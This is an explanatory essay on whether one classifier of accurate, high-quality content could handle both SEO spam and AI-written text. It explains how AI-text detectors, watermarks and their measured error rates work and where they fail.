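# Can one automatic detector of accurate, high-quality content solve both SEO spam and AI-generated text?

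## The proposal and the four properties it runs together

Search engine optimisation (SEO) means changing web pages so that they rank higher in search results. A search engine such as Google uses programs called crawlers, which follow links from page to page and store what they find in an index. When someone types a query, the engine picks matching pages from the index and ranks them. Much of what site owners do to influence that ranking is harmless or useful. Google's *Search Engine Optimization (SEO) Starter Guide* advises them to write clear titles, describe their images in words and break up long text with headings.

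SEO spam applies the same craft to pages that have little to offer. A spammer may repeat a search phrase until the text sounds unnatural, buy links from other sites because search engines use links to rank pages, or publish near-identical pages for dozens of cities that all send visitors to one place. The motive is usually money. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) describe affiliate marketing on product review pages, where the site owner earns a commission when a reader clicks a link to a shop or buys something there. Readers tend to trust their search engine and extend some of that trust to pages near the top of the results, so an owner can earn more by improving the page's ranking than by testing the products. Bevendorff and colleagues call SEO a "double-edged sword" because it makes good pages easier to find but also pushes bad ones up.

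Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made such pages very cheap to produce. They have also made them harder to spot, because keyword spam often reads like nonsense, whereas AI-written pages are coherent. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) gives this coherence as the reason that they blend into search rankings. Spammers also no longer always need human visitors, because generative search engines write answers from the pages they retrieve. *GEOHunter* (2026), which maps a network of sites built to influence those answers, describes this as a path to influence that bypasses the page's reader. Google now counts attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search results as spam, alongside attempts to manipulate the ranking.

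### The case for a single detector

Spam and bad AI text look like one problem to the person searching. Someone who wants to buy a pushchair and lands on a padded, unreliable review wastes the same amount of time whether a person or a language model wrote it. The proposal is therefore to build one classifier (a program that assigns a text to a class or gives it a score) that recognises accurate, high-quality content, regardless of where it comes from. Search engines would rank pages by this score, so spam and bad AI text would both rank low.

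Google's (2023) guidance about AI-generated content comes closest to an official version of this proposal. Google's stated aim is to reward good content "however it is produced". In the guidance, Google compares AI-generated content to the flood of mass-produced pages written by humans that people had worried about some ten years earlier. Nobody thought the answer was to ban human writing, and Google improved its ranking systems instead. Landymore, in *SEO Spammers Are Absolutely Thrilled Google Isn’t Cracking Down*, quotes a blunter statement from Danny Sullivan, who spoke for Google on search. Sullivan wrote that it is the "same issue" whether someone sets 100 humans to write pages just to rank, uses a "spinner" (software that rewords existing text), or uses an AI.

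The proposal has real advantages. It does not depend on proving who wrote a page, so it does not penalize a careful writer for using a language model or favor a human who has nothing to say. It should also keep working as AI improves, because if models learn to write accurate and useful pages, those pages will pass and readers will lose nothing. *Slop detection, not AI detection* (2026), an essay by the maker of an editing tool called Slopcheck, makes much the same case to editors, arguing that they should ask whether a piece is worth publishing, not whether an AI wrote it.

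Neither Google nor the essay proposes a single detector, though. Google describes several systems, including one for helpfulness, one that promotes original news reporting, and SpamBrain, which looks for spam. Slopcheck examines style and substance separately, and the essay warns that a draft with few findings in either check can still contain a factual error.

Others have taken the opposite approach and proposed to find good content by detecting AI. The blog post *Fingerprinting AI to prevent spam* starts from the hypothesis that the only real market for long AI-written text on the web is spam. If so, a search engine can demote whatever looks AI-written. The post accepts that the detector will sometimes flag human writing, on the grounds that a human page that reads like model output is probably poor anyway and "the outcome is the same". *Introducing SlopStop* (2025), which announces a reporting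 tool from the search engine company Kagi, defines "AI slop" as content that meets three conditions: it is AI-generated, it is deceptive or of low value, and someone made it to manipulate ranking or attention. Kagi's rule for demoting a whole website uses only the first condition, since it applies to any domain that mainly publishes AI-generated content.

All of these schemes use a measurable property of a page as a proxy for the property of interest. This can work very well if the two properties nearly always occur together. How often they do on the actual web is an empirical question, and we can ask it only if we can tell the properties apart.

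### Origin, language quality, accuracy and spam

Origin is whether a human, an AI model, or both wrote a text. Mixed cases are common enough to matter. For example, an op-ed whose author had a model organise her notes is neither purely human-written nor purely AI-written. Origin describes how a text was produced and is separate from its quality.

Language quality is how clear, coherent and correct the writing is, whether or not what it says is true. Bahri, Metzler and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality*, give a usable scale for it: 0 for text that is incomprehensible or logically inconsistent, 1 for text that is comprehensible but poorly written, with frequent grammatical errors, and 2 for text that is comprehensible and reasonably well written. They say that the quality of a web page also depends on factors their scale leaves out, including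 factual correctness and the site's reputation.

Accuracy is whether the factual claims in a text are true. It is harder to judge for a whole page than for a single claim. If thirty-nine of a page's forty claims are true, whether the page is "accurate" depends on which one is false. Some sentences make no checkable factual claim. The Slopcheck essay gives the example of a person saying they want a service to remain free, which expresses a commitment. Others are too vague to test, such as when a company claims that a new process has "dramatically improved" its work but doesn't say what changed or how anyone measured it.

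SEO spam is a page made mainly to gain ranking and revenue, with little use to the reader, so its definition depends partly on purpose. Google bans generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, which it calls "scaled content abuse", "no matter how it's created". Circumstances outside the text also matter. A site can show its own article at two addresses without breaking any rule, but republishing other people's articles without adding anything may be scraping, which Google treats as spam. A sponsored review of payday loans can break the rules because it appears on an educational site and takes advantage of that site's reputation.

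The everyday phrase "high-quality content" covers more than one of these properties, as well as other things. Google's version is expertise, experience, authoritativeness and trustworthiness, but the Starter Guide says that this set is not a ranking factor. Google would like its results to have these qualities, and its ranking systems have to select for them using features that a computer can measure.

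The four properties can vary independently. Suppose that five invented pages all answer the question of how to get lead out of tap water. (Boiling does not do it. Water leaves as steam, the lead stays behind, and what remains in the kettle is slightly more concentrated. A filter certified for lead does work.)

A city water utility publishes an accurate, AI-written guide to removing lead from tap water, which warns against boiling and explains how to choose a filter. A lifestyle magazine runs a staff writer's well-written article, which wrongly says that boiling water for ten minutes removes lead. The writer believes this and isn't selling anything. On a home repair forum, someone answers: "boil dont help w lead, water go off an lead stay so is more worse. get filter what say lead on box." A marketer copies a health department's accurate, well-written page word for word onto a thousand domains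 and surrounds it with affiliate links. Another marketer uses AI to generate fifty thousand pages overnight, including a garbled list of filters with made-up test results.

| Page | Origin | Language quality | Accuracy | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility's guide | AI | High | True | No |
| Magazine article | Human | High | False | No |
| Forum answer | Human | Medium | True | No |
| Copied health page | Human | High | True | Yes |
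| Generated filter list | AI | Low | False | Yes |

The proposal is aimed at pages like the generated list, which fails on every property, so a detector of almost any of them would catch it. The other four pages are harder. Ranking by language quality puts the magazine article, with its dangerous advice, above the forum answer. Ranking by accuracy leaves the thousand copies in place, and no program that reads only the words can tell a copy from the health department's original, because the words are the same.

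Some published pages are polished but wrong. Landymore describes an AI-written financial explainer, published by the technology site CNET, for people who knew little about money. It was grammatical and confident in tone but explained compound interest incorrectly. CNET's AI-written explainers often appeared among Google's first results even after some of them carried accuracy warnings.

### How to judge a classifier

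Most classifiers give each page a score, say between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a threshold above which pages are flagged. A lower threshold catches more of the pages the operator is looking for (the target class), but also flags more pages outside that class.

The false positive rate is the share of pages outside the target class that the classifier flags. The false negative rate is the share of pages in the target class that it misses. Precision, by contrast, is the share of flagged pages that belong to the target class, and it is often the measure that matters to a person whose page has disappeared from the results.

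Researchers also like to have one number that does not depend on the threshold, usually the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the classifier scores a random target page above a random other page. Suppose two target pages score 0.9 and 0.4, and two other pages score 0.6 and 0.1. The target page has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The AUROC is useful for comparing classifiers, but it averages over all thresholds, including many that no search engine would use. A classifier can have a high AUROC and still miss most of its targets at a threshold that allows very few false positives.

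Precision depends on the base rate (the share of all pages that belong to the target class), which neither the error rates nor the AUROC reflects. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of target pages, has a false positive rate of 1%, and runs over 10,000 pages. If 5% of the pages are targets, it flags 450 of the 500 targets and 95 of the 9,500 other pages, so 450 of the 545 flagged pages are targets, a precision of 83%. If only 0.5% are targets, it flags 45 of the 50 targets and about 100 of the 9,950 other pages, and precision drops to 31%.

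| Base rate | Targets in 10,000 pages | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 5% | 500 | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 45 | about 100 | 31% |

The classifier is the same in all three rows. In general, if *c* is the share of targets that it catches, *f* its false positive rate and *b* the base rate, then

precision = *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

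When *b* is small, precision depends almost entirely on *f*. To get precision back above 80% at a base rate of 0.5%, the operator would need to cut the false positive rate to about 0.1%, a tenth of its earlier value, while still catching as many target pages. The top row warrants some caution because a test collection with equal numbers of target and other pages, though convenient to build, makes precision look far better than it will be where targets are rare.

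All of these measures depend on someone first deciding which pages are the targets. An AI-text detector that classifies only origin and never makes a mistake would flag two of the five pages about lead, the utility's guide and the generated list. If a search engine used this detector to remove spam, the targets would be the generated list and the copied health page. The detector would still flag the same two pages, but half of what it flagged would not be spam, it would miss half of the spam, and its false positive rate would be one in three.

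AI-written, inaccurate, badly written and spam pages may make up different shares of the web. Precision depends on these base rates, so a precision figure for one property cannot simply be applied to another. Anyone who wants to give an error rate for the single detector must first decide which of the four properties it would measure.

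## How detectors tell AI-written text from human-written text

Detectors for a text's origin are more mature than those for its other properties, and several companies sell them. An AI-text detector usually looks for traces that language models leave unintentionally. It may measure how predictable the words are, apply patterns that a neural network has learned from examples, or examine how a page is organised. A company that runs a language model can also deliberately add a trace, called a watermark.

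### Predictable words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one, usually from among the likelier ones. Text from a language model therefore tends to consist of tokens that other language models also rate as likely, whereas people more often choose tokens that a model would rate as unlikely. The simplest detector averages the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a text and treats a high average as a sign of AI. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, a 2026 paper, describes this detector and uses an open model called LLaMA-3-8B to compute the probabilities.

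Perplexity puts the same quantity on a more intuitive scale. Suppose a model reads a sentence of four tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.625 as it reaches them. Their product is 0.0625, or 1/16, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 16, which is 2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had faced two equally likely tokens at every step. If another four-token sentence gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.02, the product is 0.0001 and the perplexity is 10. In general, for a text of *L* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_L,

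log perplexity = −(1/*L*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_L).

With natural logarithms, this gives 0.69 for the first sentence and 2.30 for the second. A detector based on perplexity would classify the first as AI-written and the second as human-written.

Detecting AI text by its low perplexity often fails because the detector doesn't see the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues call this the "capybara problem" in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024). They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer was unsurprising given that request, but "capybara" and "astrophysics" are an improbable pair without it, so the passage had a higher perplexity than the average human text.

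Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with two closely related models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct. It first computes the log perplexity of the text according to the Instruct version. Then, at each position in the text, it takes Falcon-7B's full list of probabilities for the next token and works out how improbable a token drawn from that list would be, on average, according to the Instruct version. The average over all positions is the log cross-perplexity. It estimates how unpredictable a machine's choices would be at the same points in the same text, however odd the subject. The detector divides one by the other:

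Binoculars score = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity.

The capybara passage had a log perplexity of 2.20 and a score of 0.73, which implies a log cross-perplexity of about 3.0. Its words were unusual, but less unusual than the two models' own predictions for such a passage. Human text scores around 1 on average. Binoculars classifies anything below 0.901 as machine text, so it classified this passage correctly.

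The detector Binoculars caught over 90% of the ChatGPT texts in collections of news, creative writing and student essays, at a false positive rate of 0.01%, without training on ChatGPT's output. Hans and colleagues tested it at such a low false positive rate because they found that a detector's AUROC often had little to do with how many AI texts it caught at false positive rates below 1%.

The score measures whether a similar language model could easily have produced a text, not whether one did. The US Constitution scores 0.76, well into the machine range, because it appears so often in training data that models can predict nearly every word. Hans and colleagues tested eleven famous texts, and three fell in the machine range. Random strings of tokens score about 1.35, further from the machine range than ordinary human writing. A garbled spam page could therefore pass as human, because a good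 model would not produce such text.

### Training on matched pairs

Commercial detectors now mostly use trained classifiers, neural networks that learn from large numbers of texts of known origin. The main difficulty is making sure they learn how human and AI writing differ, rather than some other difference between the examples. If the human examples are restaurant reviews and the AI examples are essays about climate change, a network can separate them perfectly by subject without learning anything about origin.

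Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company, Pangram Labs, dealt with this. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before AI text was common. For each human text in the training set, they had a language model write a "mirror" on the same subject and of about the same length. For a restaurant review, for example, they asked for a review of the same restaurant with the same star rating. They also removed giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay", because a classifier could learn to look for those phrases instead of studying the writing itself.

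More data of this kind stopped improving accuracy at around 40,000 examples for each type of text, and even a million examples in total did not raise it above 98%. Emi and Spero attribute this to most examples being too easy for the network to learn much from. They therefore ran the partly trained classifier over their large pool of human texts and collected those it misclassified as AI. They had a language model write a mirror of each one, added both versions to the training set and retrained the classifier, repeating the cycle until the classifier stopped improving. The false positive rate on human texts kept out of this process fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. On Wikipedia articles, which had been among the hardest, it fell from 5.34% to 0.05%.

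Pangram divides a long text into segments and scores each one before it produces an overall label. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, a 2026 study, ran whole books through version 3.3 to measure what share of each book Pangram flagged. The study describes that version, released in May 2026, as better at finding AI in long texts and disguised texts, with fewer false positives on the English of non-native writers.

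The original version of GPTZero, a rival detector, measured how predictable a text was, using perplexity and "burstiness", the variation in perplexity across the text. In *GPTZero*, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a newer version, a trained neural classifier that sorts texts into a hierarchy of categories covering human texts, AI texts and combinations of the two. They also attacked it over several rounds with paraphrasing tools and other ways of disguising AI text, to make it more robust.

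Two good detectors can disagree on real pages. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. GPTZero agreed on 88.2% of them, counting its "mixed" label as AI. Pangram labelled 108 of the 118 disputed articles AI, while GPTZero labelled them human. Nobody knows the true origin of these articles, so the comparison cannot show which detector was right.

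### The structure of a page

Detectors that depend on wording are vulnerable because anyone can change the words. Madler (2026), in *SlopShape*, asks whether a text's organisation reveals its origin regardless of its phrasing. He studies company blog posts meant to attract visitors from search engines, which are closer to the pages at issue here than student essays or novels are.

Madler collected 2,250 human posts from 268 company websites, using archived copies from before ChatGPT's release. A language model turned each post into a brief, and five AI models each wrote a new post from every brief, for a total of 11,250 AI posts. Another model answered a fixed set of multiple-choice questions about every post, such as whether it states its thesis before the first section and how it ends. Madler discarded questions whose answers were unstable or depended on formatting, which left 176 questions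 about structure and 27 about style. Madler then trained a classifier built from decision trees to predict each post's origin from the answers, and tested it on companies that were not in the training data.

The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 97.0 using structure alone. The F1 score combines precision with the share of targets caught, and macro-F1 averages the scores for human and AI posts so that the more numerous AI posts do not dominate. The typical AI post states its thesis and plan at the start, contrasts a modern approach with an outdated one, and restates the thesis at the end. Human posts varied much more, and humans wrote 146 of the 148 posts with the most unusual structures.

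In the rewording test, each AI model edited its own posts while keeping their claims and links. The edits changed an average of 73% of a post's thirteen-word sequences, yet the structural score fell only to 96.1. The score of the classifier that used only the 27 style questions fell hardly more, from 88.1 to 87.1. Structural detection therefore still works after this kind of editing, but the test gives little evidence that editing affects it less than style-based detection. Madler did not test the commercial "humanizer" tools that people use to disguise AI text.

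Despite its score of 97.0, the structural classifier also has a fairly high false positive rate, about 7%. It made 29 errors on 1,740 test posts. Nine were AI posts that it missed, so it must have flagged 20 of the 290 human posts as AI. If 5% of the posts in a collection were AI-written, fewer than half of the posts it flagged would be AI. An ordinary classifier trained on the wording made no errors on the unedited posts.

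The study has two other limitations. The human posts date from 2008 to 2022 and the AI posts from August 2026, so differences between them could reflect their age rather than who wrote them, although Madler found that the structural answers could not predict when a human post was published. He also runs Sitefire, which sells a product for making web pages more visible in AI search answers, and both people who checked the model's answers have ties to the company. He has released the code, questions and prompts, so others can repeat the work.

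The study also gives some idea of how well Binoculars still works. Madler's design copies an earlier study of AI fiction, *StoryScope*, in which Binoculars scored a macro-F1 of 55.9. With five AI texts for every human one, a program that always answered "AI" would score about 45.

### Planted patterns

A watermark gives the detector something definite to look for. In an early design that Emi and Spero describe, a secret key determines which tokens in the vocabulary are "green", and the model uses those tokens more often than it otherwise would. Anyone who has the key can count the green tokens in a text and compare the total with the number expected by chance.

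Suppose half of all tokens are green and a 200-token text contains 130 green ones. An unmarked text would contain about 100 on average and would reach 130 less than once in 10,000 times. In a 20-token text, 13 green tokens are the same proportion, but an unmarked text would reach that number about 13% of the time, so watermarks work poorly on short passages.

SynthID-Text, a watermarking method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, guides a model's choice among equally likely words in a way that acts as a key, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). It does not favor a fixed list of words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a version of this method. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" would both fit. With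 the watermark, the key and the few preceding words decide between them, instead of the usual random number.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the key gives each of the two words a score between 0 and 1, which looks random and changes with the preceding words, and that the model always picks the word with the higher score. Over a long text, this favors neither "overcast" nor "grey", so the reader notices nothing. A detector with the key can recompute the scores of the chosen words. They will average 0.5 in unmarked text and about 0.67 in marked text, because the model always picked the higher of two random scores. After a few hundred such choices, the difference is very unlikely to be luck.

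Watermarking need not lower the quality of the text, because the model still picks among words it would have used anyway. Google DeepMind gave watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between watermarked and unwatermarked answers.

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it. *Provenance, Not Proof*, an article from the United Nations University, points out how much the wording allows for technical limits, since the marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". A code of practice with around 190 signatories, including Anthropic, spells out the duties and exempts texts of under 200 tokens. According to AI World's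 *Anthropic starts watermarking Claude's output* (2026), systems already on the market have until the end of 2026 to comply.

People who publish AI text can have duties of their own when the text concerns matters of public interest. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the EU's list of such matters does not automatically include ordinary marketing, so the list may exclude much of the commercial web.

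Anthropic began watermarking with models launched from August 2 and has since added many older ones. It says that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but a complete rewrite will. A translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a human text, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detectable. Factual passages carry a weaker watermark because they leave fewer choices of words. For instance, after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica".

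A search engine could not simply adopt this as its detector of AI text. Anthropic's key identifies only Claude's output, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes access to the detector as a private preview for eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. Emi and Spero raised a more basic objection in 2024: open models without watermarks were already in circulation. The new law does not remove copies people have downloaded, so spammers can keep using them.

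Watermarks can also be forged. UNU cites researchers at ETH Zurich who queried watermarked models and learned enough about the patterns to imitate them. They could then put a false watermark on human writing with a success rate above 80%, for less than $50 in queries. The 2024 experiments tested other watermarking schemes, not Claude's.

### Measured error rates

Companies that sell detectors benefit from good results, so independent tests matter. Jabarian and Imas (2025), who declare no financial or personal conflicts of interest, tested four detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. Three were commercial (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero). The fourth was an open-source version of the language model RoBERTa that OpenAI had trained to recognise text from GPT-2.

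Jabarian and Imas's corpus contains 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a matching set of 1,992. The table shows results at a score threshold of 0.5, except for the last column, which gives the share of AI texts missed when the researchers adjusted each threshold to target a false positive rate of at most 0.5%. Ranges cover the four AI models.

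| Detector | False positive rate | AI texts missed | AI texts missed under the 0.5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.4% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 0.8–23.0% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | over 99% |

RoBERTa missed few AI texts at the 0.5 threshold only because it classified nearly every text as AI-written. Its poor result is unsurprising, since its training texts came from a model released in 2019.

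Jabarian and Imas call the limit in the last column a "policy cap". Detectors score text on different scales, so a threshold of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing for each. With a policy cap, an institution decides what rate of false accusations it can accept, sets each detector's threshold to stay within that limit, and then compares how much AI text the detectors miss. Jabarian and Imas conclude that only Pangram could meet a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy. OriginalityAI slightly exceeded the cap, at 0.55%, and still missed 23% of the texts by Claude Opus 4.

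GPTZero missed at most 2.9% of any model's texts when its false positive rate was capped at 1%, but it missed 100% under a cap of 0.5%. Its false positive rate stayed at 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which suggests that it gives nearly all texts a score close to 0 or 1. It could therefore get below 0.5% only by flagging nothing. GPTZero would be useful to an operator who could accept about seven false positives per thousand human texts, but not to one who could accept only five.

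Short passages were harder to classify. For texts of under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews and GPTZero's reached 3.3%. OriginalityAI returned no score for some of these texts. Jabarian and Imas also ran the AI texts through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites AI text to evade detection. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the texts in most categories, while Pangram missed at most 5% in any category.

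Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human texts as AI-written, but its true false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.15%. Half of those texts were excerpts from old novels, some of which contained no full stops, so they may have been unusually easy to recognise. The corpus includes no pages written to rank in search results.

Later tests with newer models have given mixed results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked seven detectors and put Pangram first, with an overall score of 0.982. GPTZero came second with 0.909, and OriginalityAI and an open-source method tied for third with 0.897.

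Detection can be less reliable when AI has rewritten human text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on scientific abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts (0.02%). Among abstracts rewritten by AI, it missed 6.5% when the model was GPT-5 and 79.8% when it was Muse-Glimmer. The study counted an abstract as missed only if Pangram called it fully human, which is the count most favorable to Pangram. A detector's good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on the next.

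General-purpose models have also become good detectors. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon identified the origin of prose with 98–99% accuracy, compared with 98% for Pangram 4.1 on the same kinds of text. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents and Pangram cost $376. At those prices, screening a million web pages would cost $27,000 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376,000 with Pangram.

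### What a positive result means

A positive result can be strong evidence of AI involvement even when the detector misses most AI text. In its worst result on the scientific abstracts, Pangram caught about 20% of the AI texts and flagged 0.02% of the human ones. At those rates, in a collection of 100,000 texts, 5,000 of them AI-written, it would flag about 1,000 AI texts and 19 human ones, so 98% of the flagged texts would be AI-written. The roughly 99,000 texts it passed would include nearly 4,000 AI texts. Passing would be very weak evidence that a human wrote a text, because it would lower the chance of AI authorship only from 5% to 4%.

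AI can write a text, edit or translate it, or supply its ideas. Anthropic says that its watermark cannot distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release drafted by a person could carry an AI signature because someone used Claude to clean it up or translate it. The ideas and the prose can also come from different sources. *Frontier models need only one text* tests the two separately, and the same three general-purpose models identified who had written the prose with 94–95% accuracy and who had supplied the ideas with 89–90% accuracy.

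None of these methods checks whether a text's claims are true. Perplexity measures how predictable a text's words are to a language model, and a popular falsehood can be as predictable as a fact. UNU calls a watermark "a provenance signal, not a truth signal". The labels on Pangram's training pairs record whether a human or an AI wrote each text, not whether it is accurate. Emi and Spero warn that AI detection cannot reliably establish whether a text is factual, and advise readers to check its sources.

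A watermark also doesn't show what a text is used for. If Claude had written both the water utility's guide and the marketer's list of filters, both could carry the same watermark, even though only the list is spam.

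## Where AI-text detectors fail

The best AI-text detectors make very few mistakes when each text is written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. Critics have argued that this accuracy cannot last because models will come to write so much like people that no detector could tell the two apart, an argument that can be stated exactly in mathematical terms.

### Is there a limit in principle?

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived an upper bound on the AUROC of any possible detector. The bound depends on one quantity, the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. Imagine every text that people might write and every text that a model might write, each with its probability. Now pick any set of texts, such as all those containing the word "delve". A human text falls into this set with one probability and an AI text with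 another. TV is the largest gap between the two probabilities that any choice of set can produce:

TV = max over all sets *E* of |P_human(*E*) − P_AI(*E*)|.

It is 0 if people and the model produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

The texts that a detector flags are one such set. The share of AI texts that it catches can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.1, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% catches at most 11% of AI texts. To catch 90% of them at that rate, TV would have to be at least 0.89. Plotting the highest possible catch rate against every false positive rate from 0 to 1, and taking the area underneath, gives the bound:

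AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.9, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995, which allows for an excellent detector. At a TV of 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, not much better than guessing.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but point out that it applies to a single text. Suppose one coin lands heads 55% of the time and another 45%. For one toss, the TV between them is 0.1, and someone who sees that toss can name the coin correctly only 55% of the time. After 400 tosses, the first coin will have given about 220 heads and the second about 180, and a guess based on the total will be right about 98% of the time. Text works the same way. Unless the two distributions are identical, the TV between large collections of text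 approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of samples needed to reach an AUROC of *A* is of the order of

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − *A*)),

so halving the distance quadruples the amount of text required.

In one experiment, a simple classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.73 on single texts and 0.97 on pairs of texts from the same source. The theory predicts an improvement, but this one is surprisingly large. If the two scores in a pair were independent and followed bell curves of equal width, the AUROC should rise only to about 0.81.

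The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Sadasivan and colleagues' bound is for a detector that sees one text. A survey of the field, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), calls the conclusion drawn from this bound pessimistic because it leaves out text length and the number of texts available. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that more text from the same source is available, which is realistic for a social media account or a website with many pages, but not for a teacher who has one essay. Their simplest theorem also requires independent samples. A second theorem allows sentences on the same topic to depend on each other, but requires more text.

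Whether a detector's errors are independent matters a good deal in practice. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* discusses a case from 2026, when NeurIPS, a large AI conference, rejected 178 position papers because the detector Pangram had flagged a large share of their segments. Suppose an honest author's paper has ten segments and Pangram has a 3% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of flagging more than half the segments is about one in seven million. If the errors all come from the author's habits of style, Pangram may flag every segment or none, and the chance could be as high as 3%. The study provides no evidence about which is closer to the truth.

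Neither theorem gives the actual value of TV, but test results give a minimum. A detector that catches 98% of AI texts and flags no human ones shows that TV is about 0.98 or more for texts of those kinds. So the bound has not yet limited the detection of text that current chatbots write from scratch. TV is much smaller for some other kinds of text, especially text to which both a person and a model contributed.

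### Human writing that AI has polished

Many scientific conferences and journals let reviewers use a language model to polish a review but not to write it. The peer-review study tested whether detectors could enforce this rule. The researchers started with 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier. They had language models write new reviews of the same papers, expand the main points of a human review into a full one, or polish a human review. For polishing, they gave the model only the review and instructed it to improve grammar, flow and clarity while preserving the structure, meaning and technical content. They discarded any polished review more than 1.25 times as long as the original.

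Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran a similar test on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half date from 2013–15, before ChatGPT, and the rest from 2023–25. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each abstract to improve the prose and wrote a new one from the article.

The table shows the share of texts that two commercial detectors flagged as AI. The review figures come from the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts. They count only texts labeled "AI", not those labeled "Mixed". The abstract figures use a score threshold of 0.5 and cover the abstracts from 2013–15.

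| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 0% | 1.0% |
| Human reviews polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| AI reviews based on a human's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| AI reviews based on the paper and guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| Human abstracts | 0% | 0% |
| Human abstracts rewritten by AI | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| AI abstracts based on the article | 97.4% | 84.3% |

The gap between 3% for polished reviews and 64% for rewritten abstracts has at least two likely causes. Karr and colleagues' prompt asked for a rewrite with at least some changes, so the model probably replaced more of the author's wording. They acknowledge that the prompt does not represent grammar correction alone. The peer-review study also counted "Mixed" results as human, which lowered its rate. If "Mixed" counts as a flag, Pangram flagged 25.3% of the polished reviews and GPTZero 89.5%. GPTZero would then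 suit a conference that bans all AI use better than Pangram would, but it would be much worse for one that allows polishing.

A rate of 3% can still harm many reviewers. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews. If all of them had been polished with AI, a 3% rate would mean 2,250 wrongful accusations, by the study's calculation. If a third had been, the number would be about 750. The risk also depends on which model the reviewer used. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen-3-30B.

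Reviews based on a human's main points are harder to judge. On average, the models expanded 163 words of points into a 679-word review. Although a person supplied the opinions and a model wrote most of the prose, Pangram labelled only 5.8% of these reviews "Mixed". According to the study, this casts doubt on Pangram Labs' claim that AI fully generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another AI conference. Some of those reviewers may have supplied the opinions themselves.

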